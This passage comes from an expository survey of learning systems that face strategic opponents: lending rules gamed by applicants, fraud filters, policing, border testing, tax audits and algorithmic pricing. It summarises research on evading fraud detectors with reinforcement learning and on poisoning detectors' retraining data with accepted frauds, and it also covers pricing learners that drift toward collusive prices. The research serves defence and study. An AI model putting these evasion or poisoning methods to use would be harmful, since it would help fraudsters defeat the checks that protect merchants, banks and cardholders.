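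The lender does not know the right standard in advance and may have little honest data from which to learn it. The algorithm's regret is how much less it earns than the best rule would have earned from honest applicants. Over $T$ applicants, regret grows with $\sqrt T$, multiplied by a factor of roughly $(1-\delta)^{-d}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\delta$ is how far applicants can alter them. With $\delta = 0.5$, the factor is 4 for two features and 1,024 for ten.

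A second algorithm accepts everyone for a fixed period. Nobody then has any reason to alter an application, so the lender collects unaltered data and uses them to set its rule afterwards. The algorithm's regret is of order $dT^{2/3}$. The two algorithms compare as follows for a million applicants, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Number of features | Learning only from applicants above the bar | Accepting everyone first |
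|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| 10 | about 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

With ten features and a million applicants, the first guarantee is useless, and accepting everyone at first is much better. Harris and colleagues also combine the two algorithms to get the smaller of their two regrets without knowing the number of applicants in advance.

Both results assume that applicants come at random from a fixed population, whatever rule the lender announces. That is plausible for people who need a loan anyway, but not for the online shop, because a fraud ring that learned the shop was accepting every order would send as many as it could. The ring would not need to disguise those orders, so the data would be honest in Harris and colleagues' sense, but they would greatly overstate how much fraud the shop normally faces. A third algorithm works even when an opponent chooses the applicants. It uses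 a version of EXP3 to select from a very large set of rules. With ten features, its regret over a million applicants is about 316,000, and the computation needed for each decision grows exponentially with the number of features.

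## Payment fraud: criminals who test the system and change tactics

A fraud ring learns about a shop's fraud filter much faster than the shop learns about the ring. The ring knows within seconds whether an order has gone through, while the shop may wait two months for the chargeback. But each test is also a real attempt at fraud, which makes testing expensive for the ring.

### What a card thief can find out

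Someone attacking an image classifier can usually test many altered images before the real attack. A card thief can't practice this way because, as *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) points out, every attempt is a real transaction, and a refusal may also block the card. At the card prices Manapat gives, losing 100 cards while testing would cost a thief $500 to $2,000.

The thief sets some of the details that the system examines, such as the amount, and knows others, such as the card's brand. But fraud-detection systems also compare each payment with the card's earlier payments and with recent activity at the same merchant. A $400 payment can look ordinary on one card and suspicious on another. To see a card's history, a thief would need something like malware on the cardholder's device, which is much harder to arrange than buying a card number. Most fraudsters don't seem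 to try, since earlier research cited in the paper suggests that a cardholder's past spending does not influence the first fraud on a newly stolen card.

Even an approved payment gives the thief less information than it seems to. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, note that investigators may still block the card afterwards, and that automatic checks limit how often anyone can use one card. The filter may also change before the thief has worked it out. A ring with unlimited cards could use each one once and work out the filter before it changed, but the paper does not establish how many cards a real ring would need.

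Thieves have one advantage over most attackers because investigators look at only the few most suspicious payments. A fraudulent payment has to get past the program, but it doesn't have to look natural to a person.

### A reinforcement learner in the fraudster's role

The FRAUD-RLA attack uses reinforcement learning. It divides a transaction's features into those the attacker controls ($x_c$), those the attacker knows but can't change ($x_k$), and those the attacker can't see ($x_u$). On each attempt, the attacker observes $x_k$, chooses $x_c$, and receives a reward of 1 if the detector lets the transaction through and 0 if not. Each attempt uses a new card that doesn't depend on earlier choices, so each episode has a single step and the task is a contextual bandit problem, with $x_k$ as the context.

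The attacker uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes its policy in small steps. The policy is a bell-shaped distribution over the values the attacker can set, and it shifts towards values that got past the detector. The attacker also learns which values go together, such as a large amount and a luxury shop. It starts without any payment data and has no access to the detector's internal workings.

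The detector combined a trained model with a rule that refused any transaction containing a very extreme value. The model was either a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, or a neural network. Lunghi and colleagues used three sources of data:

- a simulator of customers and shops, which keeps track of card and merchant histories
- about 250,000 real European card payments from September 2013, with disguised features
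- artificial clusters of points at three levels of difficulty.

The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded on the first two. The last column gives the best result for Mimicry, a simpler attack that copies genuine payments and so needs a sample of them.

| Data and detector | What the attacker controls | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, forest | everything | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
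| Simulator, forest | all but the histories | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Simulator, network | everything | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Simulator, network | all but the histories | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
| Real payments, forest | everything | 87% | 90% | 91% | 99% |
| Real payments, forest | a quarter of features | 46% | 57% | 64% | 34% |
| Real payments, network | everything | 87% | 90% | 93% | 94% |
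| Real payments, network | a quarter of features | 88% | 94% | 96% | 26% |

The rows where the attacker lacks full control are closer to a real thief's position, and in them the type of detector affected the attacker's success more than anything the attacker learned. On the simulated payments, the forest and the network caught almost the same share of ordinary frauds, 82 and 81 per cent. But the attacker beat the network 97 per cent of the time and the forest only 28 per cent. A shop comparing the two models on past frauds would have had no reason to prefer the forest.

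The artificial clusters gave a similar result. An attacker who controlled a quarter of the features beat the network in 87 to 96 per cent of attempts at every level of difficulty. The same attacker beat the forest in 3 and 7 per cent of attempts on the two easier problems and in 61 per cent on the hardest, where the forest also did badly on ordinary data.

The ring could profit even with a 28 per cent success rate. Out of 4,000 attempts, 1,120 would succeed and 2,880 would be refused. If the ring lost a $10 card with each refusal, the lost cards would cost about $26 per success, which is little if the goods resell for $500. Finding thousands of working cards would be harder for the ring than paying for them.

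The detector never retrained during the attack, and the attacker learned the result of each attempt immediately. Lunghi and colleagues say the attack is not ready for use against a real system, partly because it ignores limits on how often a fraudster can try. But the experiment also made the attacker's task harder by using a much stricter detector than a commercial one could be. The researchers balanced the data so that half the transactions were fraudulent, and the forest's scores on the simulated payments imply that it refused about 4 per cent of genuine ones, compared with the 0.1 per cent that Stripe reports.

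Retraining would probably have reduced the attacker's success. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for ESP Cheater Simulation* (2025) tested this with simulated players who cheat in a video game by using hidden information. Against a fixed detector, the cheater could keep adjusting in the same direction, and it gained more at any given level of suspicion than against a detector that trained alongside it. However, a shop can't retrain against new frauds until it knows about them. A fraud ring making 100 attempts a day would make 1,000 in ten days, long before most of the chargebacks arrived.

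Results like these also depend on which changes the experimenter allows. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) attacked a neural network trained on loan records. When they generated attacks freely and then discarded impossible records, such as loans whose instalments didn't match their terms, only 3.7 successful attacks remained on average. When the attack followed those rules from the start and changed only fields a borrower could influence, 2,832 succeeded. On a set of online payments, following the rules also produced more usable attacks, but restricting the attacker to fields it could actually change suppressed them. A test can therefore make a detector look too safe if the simulated attacker produces mostly impossible records, or too weak if it can edit data that a real thief couldn't.

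### How FraudFox updates

Amazon already uses a system that adapts as fraud labels arrive. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe how it combines risk scores from several separate programs. It multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a fraud probability $y$. When the true label $z$ arrives (1 for fraud, 0 for honest), it changes the weights:

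$$w_t = w_{t-1} + a\,K_t\,(z_t - y_t).$$

The term $z_t - y_t$ is the prediction error. The gain $K_t$ comes from a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking something that changes over time. The gain is larger when the system is less certain about its weights. Suppose FraudFox gives an order a fraud probability of 0.2 and the order proves fraudulent, so the error is 0.8. If the gain for one of the scores is 0.5, that score's weight rises by 0.4.

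With $a = 1$, the system's uncertainty falls with every label, so later labels move the weights less. That would suit a fixed environment, but fraud patterns change, so FraudFox can set $a$ higher. This increases the correction and keeps uncertainty higher, so new labels continue to matter. Above $a = 2$, each new label increases the uncertainty. This is how FraudFox gradually forgets old patterns.

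FraudFox also gives some orders more influence than others. Butler and colleagues expect fraudsters to probe the system and then gather just below the line at which it starts investigating orders. An order at distance $D$ from that line gets the importance weight

$$\gamma = \beta e^{-\alpha D},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are adjustable constants. With $\alpha = 10$, an order at a distance of 0.05 counts about 12 times as much as one at 0.3. There is no known best value for either constant, so the system tries many combinations. It keeps those for which no alternative does better on both the number of investigations and the fraud caught per investigation, and staff choose among them.

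### When to pass an order

The line itself comes from a comparison of costs. Let $v$ be the price of an order and $s$ the probability that it is fraudulent. Passing an honest order earns the margin $m$ times the price, and passing a fraudulent one loses $d$ times the price. An investigation costs $c$, plus $f$ in lost goodwill if the customer is honest. The expected results are

$$\text{pass: } (1-s)vm - svd, \qquad \text{investigate: } -c-(1-s)f.$$

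Passing is better when

$$s < \frac{vm+c+f}{v(m+d)+f}.$$

Suppose the margin is 10 per cent, a fraud loses 90 per cent of the price, an investigation costs $5 and the loss of goodwill costs $10. The limit is $(5+5+10)/(50+10) = 0.33$ for a $50 order and $(50+5+10)/(500+10) = 0.13$ for a $500 order. If both orders have a fraud probability of 0.2, investigating either one loses $13 on average. The shop should pass the $50 order, which loses only $5 on average, and investigate the $500 order, which would lose $50 on average if passed. An order below about $5.56 should always pass, since even a certain fraud would cost less than an investigation.

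The rule leaves out the margin on honest orders that the shop investigates, as if every investigation lost the sale. If honest customers still bought the goods after a check, the limit would fall to $(c+f)/(vd+f)$, which is 0.27 for the $50 order and 0.03 for the $500 one, so the shop would investigate far more of the expensive orders.

The rule also takes the fraud probability as given, although fraudsters respond to the rule. A $500 order with a fraud probability of 0.12 passes, because passing it is about $4 better than investigating it. If a fraud ring discovers that such orders pass and the true fraud rate among them rises to 0.3, each one that passes loses $100 on average, compared with $12 for an investigation. The extra weight near the line should help the system correct its probabilities, but only after the frauds are discovered.

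### What the evidence for FraudFox shows

The main evidence is a chart of fraud losses over time, which marks FraudFox's launch and shows visibly lower losses with it than without it. Butler and colleagues smoothed the data with a moving average, and they don't quantify the reduction or describe a randomised comparison. Losses can also fall after a launch because of the season, another change to the system or a fraud ring moving elsewhere. The chart covers only missed fraud, so it doesn't rule out that FraudFox caught more fraud by sending more honest customers to investigators.

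The second test used artificial data with two risk scores, one almost perfect and one almost random. At step 30 the scores swapped quality. Errors jumped for every version of the system and stayed high for the one that didn't adapt. FraudFox recovered, and did so faster when it forgot old data. This confirms that forgetting helps after a sudden change, but the swap didn't depend on what the system did. An opponent might wait for FraudFox to recover and then change tactics again. Neither test isolates the effect of the extra weight near the line.

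### When accepted frauds become training data

Fast updating can also give the attacker a lever, because a fraud that gets through counts as a good payment until somebody reports it. The ring can then tamper with the reward without access to the records. Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, simulated such an attack using real transfers from an Italian bank with artificial frauds added. The attacker had malware on the devices of 30 victims and could see their past transfers. It repeated the same cycle for two months:

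1. It trained its own imitation of the bank's detector on other data.
2. It designed a fraudulent transfer and lowered the amount until the imitation accepted it.
3. It sent the transfer, and if the bank accepted it, the bank added it to its training data as legitimate.
4. After the bank retrained, the attacker tried larger amounts.

An attacker with no knowledge of the bank's system stole between €42,000 and €350,000, depending on the detector and on how greedy the attacker was. The bank eventually caught at least one fraudulent transfer for 54 to 91 per cent of the victims, but often after others had succeeded. An attacker with full knowledge of the system was never caught and stole up to €1.03 million. The random forest again performed better than the neural network.

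Retraining weekly instead of fortnightly made no substantial difference, except when the attacker had full knowledge of the neural network. In that case, the attacker stole between €729,000 and €914,000 with weekly retraining, compared with between €461,000 and €555,000 with fortnightly retraining. This suggests that frequent retraining can increase losses, but the result comes from one detector and assumes a level of knowledge that Paladini and colleagues consider hardly achievable in practice.

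The experiment did not include a bank that never retrained, so we can't tell how much of the theft depended on retraining. In the tests with limited knowledge, the accepted frauds made up only about one record in 4,000 to one in 9,000, which seems too few to change the whole model much. They could have a larger effect through the victims' histories. The detector compares each transfer with the customer's earlier accepted ones, so a successful €500 fraud makes a later €900 one look more normal even if the model stays the same.

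To defend against the attack, Paladini and colleagues changed details of genuine transfers, such as the recipient and connection. They then took the altered transfers that fooled the detector, labelled them "fraud" and added them to the training data. This almost stopped the attack on XGBoost, a common tree-based model, when the attacker's knowledge was limited. It also raised the number of false alarms by 13 to 83 per cent, depending on the model.

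### How quickly should a shop update?

Unlike the simulated victims, real cardholders dispute payments they don't recognise. Waiting 60 days for those disputes, as Manapat does, keeps most undetected frauds out of the training data. But it also means that even a shop that retrains every day learns of a new tactic about two months late.

A shop could use confirmed frauds immediately and wait only before treating other payments as legitimate. Its most recent data would then consist entirely of frauds, so it would have to correct for that imbalance.

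Opinions differ on how much the ring could gain by influencing the training data. Lunghi and colleagues (2023) consider it very hard to insert enough payments to affect a large system, but note that retraining can give recent data disproportionate influence. FraudFox gives extra weight to orders near the line, which could increase that influence further. The ring might place and pay for genuine orders near the line that resemble its planned frauds, so that the system learns to treat similar orders as legitimate. Nobody has tested whether this would be profitable after the cost of the goods.

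*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* analyses how quickly each side adapts relative to the other. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers do best by writing messages that get past it. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their messages weekly, they do better with messages that will still get through after it has retrained on them. Ride-hailing drivers have exploited a fast pricing program this way by logging off together until the apparent shortage raised fares.

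The paper proves that in one standard model, where people can change their features but not the true outcome, both the decision-maker and its opponents prefer that the opponents move first. But that result assumes the decision-maker can observe the new behaviour and its outcomes quickly. A shop waiting for chargebacks is usually slower than a ring that sees approvals immediately, however often the shop retrains its filter. The shop therefore has more to gain from choosing a filter that will still work after the ring responds than from reacting to the last attack.

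### How tactics have shifted in practice

British figures show how long one defence against card fraud remained effective. Banks introduced strong customer authentication, an extra check such as a one-time passcode, for many online payments. *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023*, an article by the consumer organisation Which?, reports that the industry credited two years of this rollout with a fall in card fraud. Remote purchase fraud rose again in 2024, and the trade body UK Finance warned that criminals were tricking people into revealing their passcodes, The Independent reported. Which? reported that by 2025 remote card fraud had reached a record 3.2 million cases, up 13 per cent in a year. Criminals were also using stolen passcodes to register victims' cards in digital wallets.

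The average fraud also became smaller. UK Finance figures in Verafin's *Fraud remains a national security threat as criminals steal almost £1.3 billion* show that losses from payments the account holder didn't authorise fell by 5 per cent in 2025, to £703.4 million, while cases rose by 11 per cent, to 3.81 million. The average loss per case therefore fell by about 14 per cent, to £185. Which? suggests that fraudsters may be choosing smaller payments to avoid banks' defences. A rule like FraudFox's would encourage that choice, since it tolerates more risk on cheap orders.

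UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) counts cards and accounts, not people or individual payments. The loss per card could therefore also have fallen because banks blocked stolen cards sooner, even if thieves made purchases of the same size, or because thieves spread the same thefts over more cards.

Payment fraud in the European Economic Area rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, according to a joint report by the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025). It remained at about 0.002 per cent of the value of all payments. Strong authentication still worked against the types of fraud it was designed to stop, but criminals increasingly manipulated people into making payments themselves. A program that looks for signs of a stranger using the account has much less to detect when the real customer makes the payment.

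These annual totals show changes over one or two years and combine the work of many separate criminals, so they can't show whether a particular ring changes tactics within days of a filter update. A shop would need to know that to set its retraining schedule.

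## Tax audits, border checks and policing: public bodies that learn where to look

Like the insurers described earlier, tax offices, border agencies and police forces learn mainly from the cases they find suspicious enough to inspect. Their reward is what an inspection finds, such as unpaid tax, an infected traveller or a crime. The people they inspect differ in how much they can react. A tourist can do little about a border check, but a wealthy taxpayer can hire advisers who have seen years of audits.

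Inspections can miss violations. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported in 2024 that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, adjusts the results of its random audits to account for evasion that its examiners missed. The adjustment nearly doubles the estimate of the tax individuals fail to report, from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. A program rewarded only for audit results would therefore learn to look for the kinds of evasion that examiners are good at spotting.

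### Patrols that return to the same streets

Predictive policing programs use past crime records to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows how such a program can go wrong even if nobody reacts to it, because patrols discover crime only where they go, a problem known as selective labels.

In their model, one officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds balls in two colours, one for each area, which represent the crimes recorded there. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area that matches its colour. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour to the urn.

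If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on the starting records and early luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely, including one that sends nearly all patrols to A. If the rates are 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, the officer eventually goes only to B.

B can take a very long time to build a large lead in records. If the two areas start with equal and plentiful records, B's have to grow about 2,000-fold before they outnumber A's by two to one. Until then, the starting records matter more than the difference in crime. Deleting old records speeds up the process. In a simulation based on two areas of Oakland, California, each record had a 1 per cent chance of being deleted every round. Within 1,000 simulated days, the model was sending nearly every patrol to the area with 56.7 per cent of the crime.

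Whether this is a failure depends on the goal. An officer who wants to find as many crimes as possible should always go to the busier area. Ensign and colleagues want each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime, and a program that never sends patrols to an area cannot learn that area's share or detect a rise in crime there.

Residents' reports help because they reach the police no matter where officers patrol. If reports and patrol discoveries count equally, the paper's formula sends about 60 per cent of patrols to the busier Oakland area, close to the right share. But the formula assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that they don't.

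The paper's remedy is to discard some of the patrol records. Suppose the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B, and finds a crime on one day in ten in each area. The records show 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The program drops each record with a probability equal to the chance of patrolling that area, so it keeps 10 per cent of A's records and 90 per cent of B's, which leaves nine from each on average. This corrects the same bias as importance weighting, but discards data to do so. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, the corrected predictions stayed around the right shares but were still noisy.

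The model's offenders do not move to quieter areas or learn the patrol schedule, so the study is not evidence about how offenders respond to predictive policing.

### Testing travellers at the Greek border

In the summer of 2020, Greece could test only a fraction of its arriving travellers for COVID-19. From 6 August to 1 November, a system called Eva chose whom to test at all 40 points of entry. It is one of the few bandit systems that a government has run nationwide, and Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it worked:

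1. Each household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arrival, which gave its country and region of origin and its members' ages and genders.
2. Eva grouped travellers into types, mainly by country, and estimated each type's infection rate from about two weeks of test results.
3. It gave each type a score that rose with the estimated infection rate and with the uncertainty of the estimate, then allocated each port's tests accordingly.
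4. Laboratories returned the results within two days, and Eva updated its estimates.

Because the score included uncertainty, Eva assigned some tests to types with little data. Without those tests, it would soon have had no recent data on types with moderate infection rates, and could have missed a sudden outbreak among them. Learning was slow because only about two in 1,000 tested travellers were infected. At that rate, 500 tests of one type find one case on average, and find none 37 per cent of the time. Eva's statistical method therefore also used results from other types when a type had few of its own.

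In August and September, Eva found 1.85 times as many asymptomatic infected travellers as random testing would have found with the same number of tests. In October the figure was 1.36. By then, fewer people were arriving and Greece was testing about 31 per cent of them, up from 18 per cent, so the choice of whom to test mattered less. Eva also beat rules based on each country's published cases, deaths or share of positive tests, by 25 to 45 per cent in the peak season and 9 to 14 per cent in October. Those published figures gave almost no indication of which countries' travellers were high-risk.

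Because Greece did not run random testing alongside Eva, Bastani and colleagues estimated what random testing would have found by importance weighting Eva's own tests, much as Manapat did for blocked payments. The method is more reliable here than against a fraud ring, because a different testing rule would hardly have changed who was infected on arrival.

Travellers did react to a more visible rule. Greece used Eva's estimates to help decide when to "grey-list" a country, requiring travellers from there to have a negative test before they arrived. Tests were expensive and hard to get, and grey-listing cut travel from a country by about 39 per cent. This is the only behavioural response the study measured, and travellers were responding to a public requirement that officials approved, not to Eva's choice of whom to test. The study doesn't show whether anyone gave false details on the form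 or chose a port that tested fewer people.

### Choosing audits while measuring evasion

Taxpayers file a return every year, so they have much more time to adapt than tourists. The IRS audits a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and it separately audits returns that look suspicious. Random audits burden many honest people, but the returns chosen for targeted audits don't represent those of other taxpayers. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues worked with the IRS to test whether a single set of audits could do both jobs (*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, 2022).

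The researchers replayed the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as if those returns were the whole population. For each year, a learning algorithm received 500 pieces of information about each of more than 10,000 returns and selected 600 to audit. Its reward was the extra tax the real audits of those returns had found. Audit results arrived after a delay, so the selections for 2008 could use only those from 2006 or earlier.

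The greedy method audits the 600 returns with the highest predicted reward. The researchers' method, adaptive bin sampling, groups returns by predicted reward, draws more often from the high-risk groups and picks at random within each group. Each return's chance of selection is known, so the method can use importance weighting to estimate evasion in the whole population. The table shows averages over 20 repetitions. "Bias" is how far the estimate was off on average, and "spread" is its standard deviation.

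| Method | Tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Greedy, with 10% chosen at random | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Bin sampling, aimed at revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Bin sampling, aimed more at accuracy | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

All four targeted methods found more than three times as much tax as random selection, and the differences among them are within the margin of error. The greedy method did well without deliberate exploration. Henderson and colleagues suggest that noise in its predictions and year-to-year variation in the returns were enough to make it explore by accident. They warn that this may not hold with more returns and a larger budget.

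Bin sampling removed nearly all the bias but made each estimate much noisier. In a single repetition, its revenue-seeking version was typically off by 31 per cent, compared with about 19 per cent for the greedy method once bias and spread are combined. With 15,000 audits instead of 600, the spread should fall to about a fifth of its size, giving 6 per cent for bin sampling and 3 per cent for random selection. The greedy method's bias does not shrink predictably with more audits, which is why the IRS treats unbiased estimates as a priority.

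The choice of method also affected who faced an audit. Methods that found more tax tended to pick people with higher incomes. A version of UCB, which favours uncertain options, picked even more of them because its predictions were least reliable at high incomes, but it did not find more tax.

Taxpayers filed all these returns before the algorithms existed, so they could not have reacted to them. The random audits also covered different people each year, so the data could not show how someone behaved after an audit. Henderson and colleagues state that they did not consider deterrence, which is one of the IRS's aims. The reward they used could also undermine deterrence. If auditing a certain kind of business persuaded its owners to pay in full, later audits would find nothing, the learner would direct audits elsewhere, and the owners might start evading again.

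### Simulated evaders and auditors

Promoters of tax shelters react to enforcement. After the authorities disallowed a shelter called BOSS and changed their audits to detect it, a variant called "Son of BOSS" got past the new checks. *Detecting tax evasion* (Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues, 2016) simulates this kind of contest, with schemes and audit rules that evolve in response to each other.

In one scheme they studied, Mr Jones owns 99 per cent of a $200 hotel through partnerships. His share is worth $198, but for tax purposes it cost him $119, so he would owe tax on a $79 gain if the hotel were sold. Before the sale, a family trust he controls buys the partnership share that holds the hotel. The trust pays with a $198 promissory note that it never intends to honour, and uses a tax rule to reset the recorded cost to $198. The hotel then sells for $200, and Mr Jones has no taxable gain.

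The simulation contains 100 schemes, each a series of transactions, and 100 audit score sheets. Each score sheet divides a fixed number of points among suspicious events, and the points a scheme collects determine its chance of an audit, $s$. If a scheme produces a deductible loss of $d$, it scores $d(1-s)$ and the score sheet scores $-d(1-s)$. The better schemes and score sheets survive into the next generation, with random changes.

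Hemberg and colleagues ran three versions 100 times each.

- When no score sheet could recognise the hotel scheme, the evaders discovered it in 34 per cent of runs within 100 generations. It then took over, and the auditors had no answer.
- When score sheets could recognise every profitable scheme, the auditors kept evasion to a minimum.
- When every score sheet had to ignore one type of event, to represent limited resources, neither side settled. Evaders moved to whatever most auditors were ignoring, the auditors slowly caught up, and the evaders moved again.

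New schemes spread quickly in the third version, while audit rules took longer to adjust. Hemberg and colleagues say this matches real audits, but they added the blind spot to produce such cycles, used a much simplified tax law and had no taxpayer data. Their simulation therefore can't be used to estimate how fast real evaders move. It does show how evaders can react to audits, which a replay of old returns leaves out. In the third version, evaders are abandoning last year's most productive audit target, so a learner that relies on past results targets them too late. The two-year gap in the IRS replay would add to this delay.

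The greedy audit method also has blind spots, because it never audits returns it rates as low-risk. A tax adviser who discovered what those returns had in common could give clients' returns the same features. Random selection gives every return some chance of an audit, so it may deter evasion as well as measure it, but neither study tested this.

### Audit selection at the IRS since 2025

The IRS's newer models for selecting audits use audit results less than the replay might suggest. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a review by the Treasury inspector general who oversees the agency, covers models for individuals, mid-sized corporations and large partnerships. These models search current returns for unusual patterns and do not rely on past audit results.

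Such models have no outcome signal, so they avoid the loop in the policing example. But an unusual return may be correct, and without audit results, a model cannot distinguish it from an incorrect one. A scheme could also stop looking unusual once enough taxpayers adopted it. TIGTA recommended using audit results to refine the models, and the IRS agreed, subject to staffing.

The review also found that the IRS had no process for checking whether the models did better than earlier methods. IRS managers estimated that one model could bring in an extra $26.1 million a year, but only because it freed 14 employees from sorting returns by hand to work on audits. The estimate therefore doesn't show that the model picks better cases.

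The IRS had 126 active AI projects in June 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), compared with the 10 it reported in August 2022. Of the 126, 43 dealt with tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of those were in operation. The software usually produces a risk score or a recommendation, and an official decides whether to act on it. This check may prevent some bad audits, but it makes importance weighting difficult because nobody knows the probability that an official will approve a given audit.

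The supply of audit results is also shrinking. Money (2026) reports that the IRS has lost nearly a third of its audit staff. Officials told GAO that with fewer audits they may lack the data to train new models, or to retrain existing ones when a new tax law changes how people behave. One said the agency might not deploy a model for ranking returns because there may be nobody left to carry out the audits.

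The IRS has been piloting the use of AI to choose the sample for its random research audits. If the number of these audits also fell by a third, the margin of error on a simple random estimate would grow by about 22 per cent, and the IRS would find it harder to tell whether taxpayers had responded to its new methods.

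## Pricing algorithms, rivals and regulators

Software that sets prices for a petrol station or online shop has a simple reward, profit. The profit from any price depends on what competitors charge, and competitors can often see the price and respond within minutes. Competition authorities also watch prices, because sellers that all keep prices high earn more than they would by competing. Economists call this collusion, but the law mainly targets explicit agreements to collude, and a program that arrives at high prices by trial and error makes no such agreement.

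### Two learners in a simulated market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pairs of Q-learning programs compete in a simulated market. Each program sells one product, which costs 1 to make. Customers can buy either product or neither, and seller 1's sales at prices $p_1$ and $p_2$ are

$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}.$$

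If each seller ignored the future and set its most profitable price given the other's, both would charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 per period, which is the competitive level. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337 per period on each.

The programs know none of this. In each period, a program goes through four steps.

1. It notes the two prices from the previous period. There are 15 possible prices, so there are 225 possible states.
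2. It picks a price. With probability $e^{-\beta t}$ it picks at random, and otherwise it picks the price with the highest value in its table for that state.
3. It collects its profit $\pi$.
4. It updates one of the table's 3,375 cells:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big].$$

In the main experiment, $\alpha = 0.15$, $\delta = 0.95$ and $\beta = 0.000004$. The program therefore still picks two thirds of its prices at random after 100,000 periods, and about 2 per cent after a million.

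The last term in the formula makes high prices possible. Undercutting the rival brings a large profit now but leads to a state in which the program has just undercut. If the rival charges a low price in that state, the state's value falls, and so does the value of undercutting.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome as a profit gain, where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit. The gain averaged 0.85 over 1,000 sessions, or a profit of about 0.32 per seller. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 across a wide range of values for $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The gain was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

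### What happens after a price cut

To find out why neither program cut its price, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to do so for a single period. Suppose both had settled at 1.78, where each earns 0.323. The best one-period cut, to about 1.60, raises the first program's profit by 0.032 to 0.355. In the next period the rival drops its price to about 1.54. If both charge that, each earns 0.250, which is 0.073 less than at 1.78. Prices then climb back, usually within five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable overall in more than 95 per cent of cases, and the researchers interpret the rival's response as punishment.

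Two further results support the view that the programs kept prices high by punishing price cuts. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish anyone, charged close to the competitive price. After a small forced price cut, both programs charged less than the forced price before raising their prices again, which a simple drift back to the old price would not explain.

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) used 1,024 pairs of programs to reproduce the high prices and the response to a price cut, but they dispute the interpretation. They stopped all learning and tested the finished programs in other ways.

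- When they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it did after an undercut.
- They paired each program with an opponent that would keep its price high until undercut and then compete forever. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the programs undercut it and lost the high price for good.
- In 89 per cent of pairs, prices returned to the same point or cycle from every one of the 225 states, so recovery after a cut says little about what caused it.

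Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the programs keep prices high because they never try the price cuts that would be profitable. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) calls collusion "genuine" if rewards and punishments sustain it, and "spurious" if the programs merely fail to discover profitable undercutting. Buyers pay the same high price either way, but if Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right, a regulator that looks for punishment would be looking for the wrong thing.

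### Slow learning and artificial markets

With settings in the middle of the tested range, the programs took 850,000 periods on average to settle. That is about eight years if they set a price every five minutes, or 97 years if they set one every hour. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise much earlier, and that firms could train their programs in a simulator first.

Pricing programs trained in advance coordinate much less well with new partners, because each has learned to coordinate with one particular partner. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It rose again as the programs kept learning, and their behavior settled in less than a tenth of the time it originally took. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso changed the partners without allowing further learning. Their price index, where 0 is the competitive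 level and 1 is the monopoly level, fell from 0.669 to 0.134.

With the amount of training fixed, increasing the number of available prices from 15 to 200 reduced the index from 0.64 to 0.23. Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 0.70 with 100 prices, but they let training continue until behaviour stabilised.

*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) objects more broadly that there is no evidence that Q-learning is especially important or widespread in real pricing. The choice of algorithm can also determine the result. In one simple game that the paper cites, UCB always learned to cooperate, while epsilon-greedy never did.

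### A seller that knows how its rival learns

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible plan against each trained pricing program, counting every later response, and found that it would raise the other seller's profit by 17.5 per cent on average. The gain was 10.4 per cent in five pairs trained more closely to Calvano and colleagues' original procedure. Calvano and colleagues had thought that an opponent could gain very little from exploiting their programs. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read it, that earlier calculation considered only a single change of price, after which the seller went back to its old behaviour.

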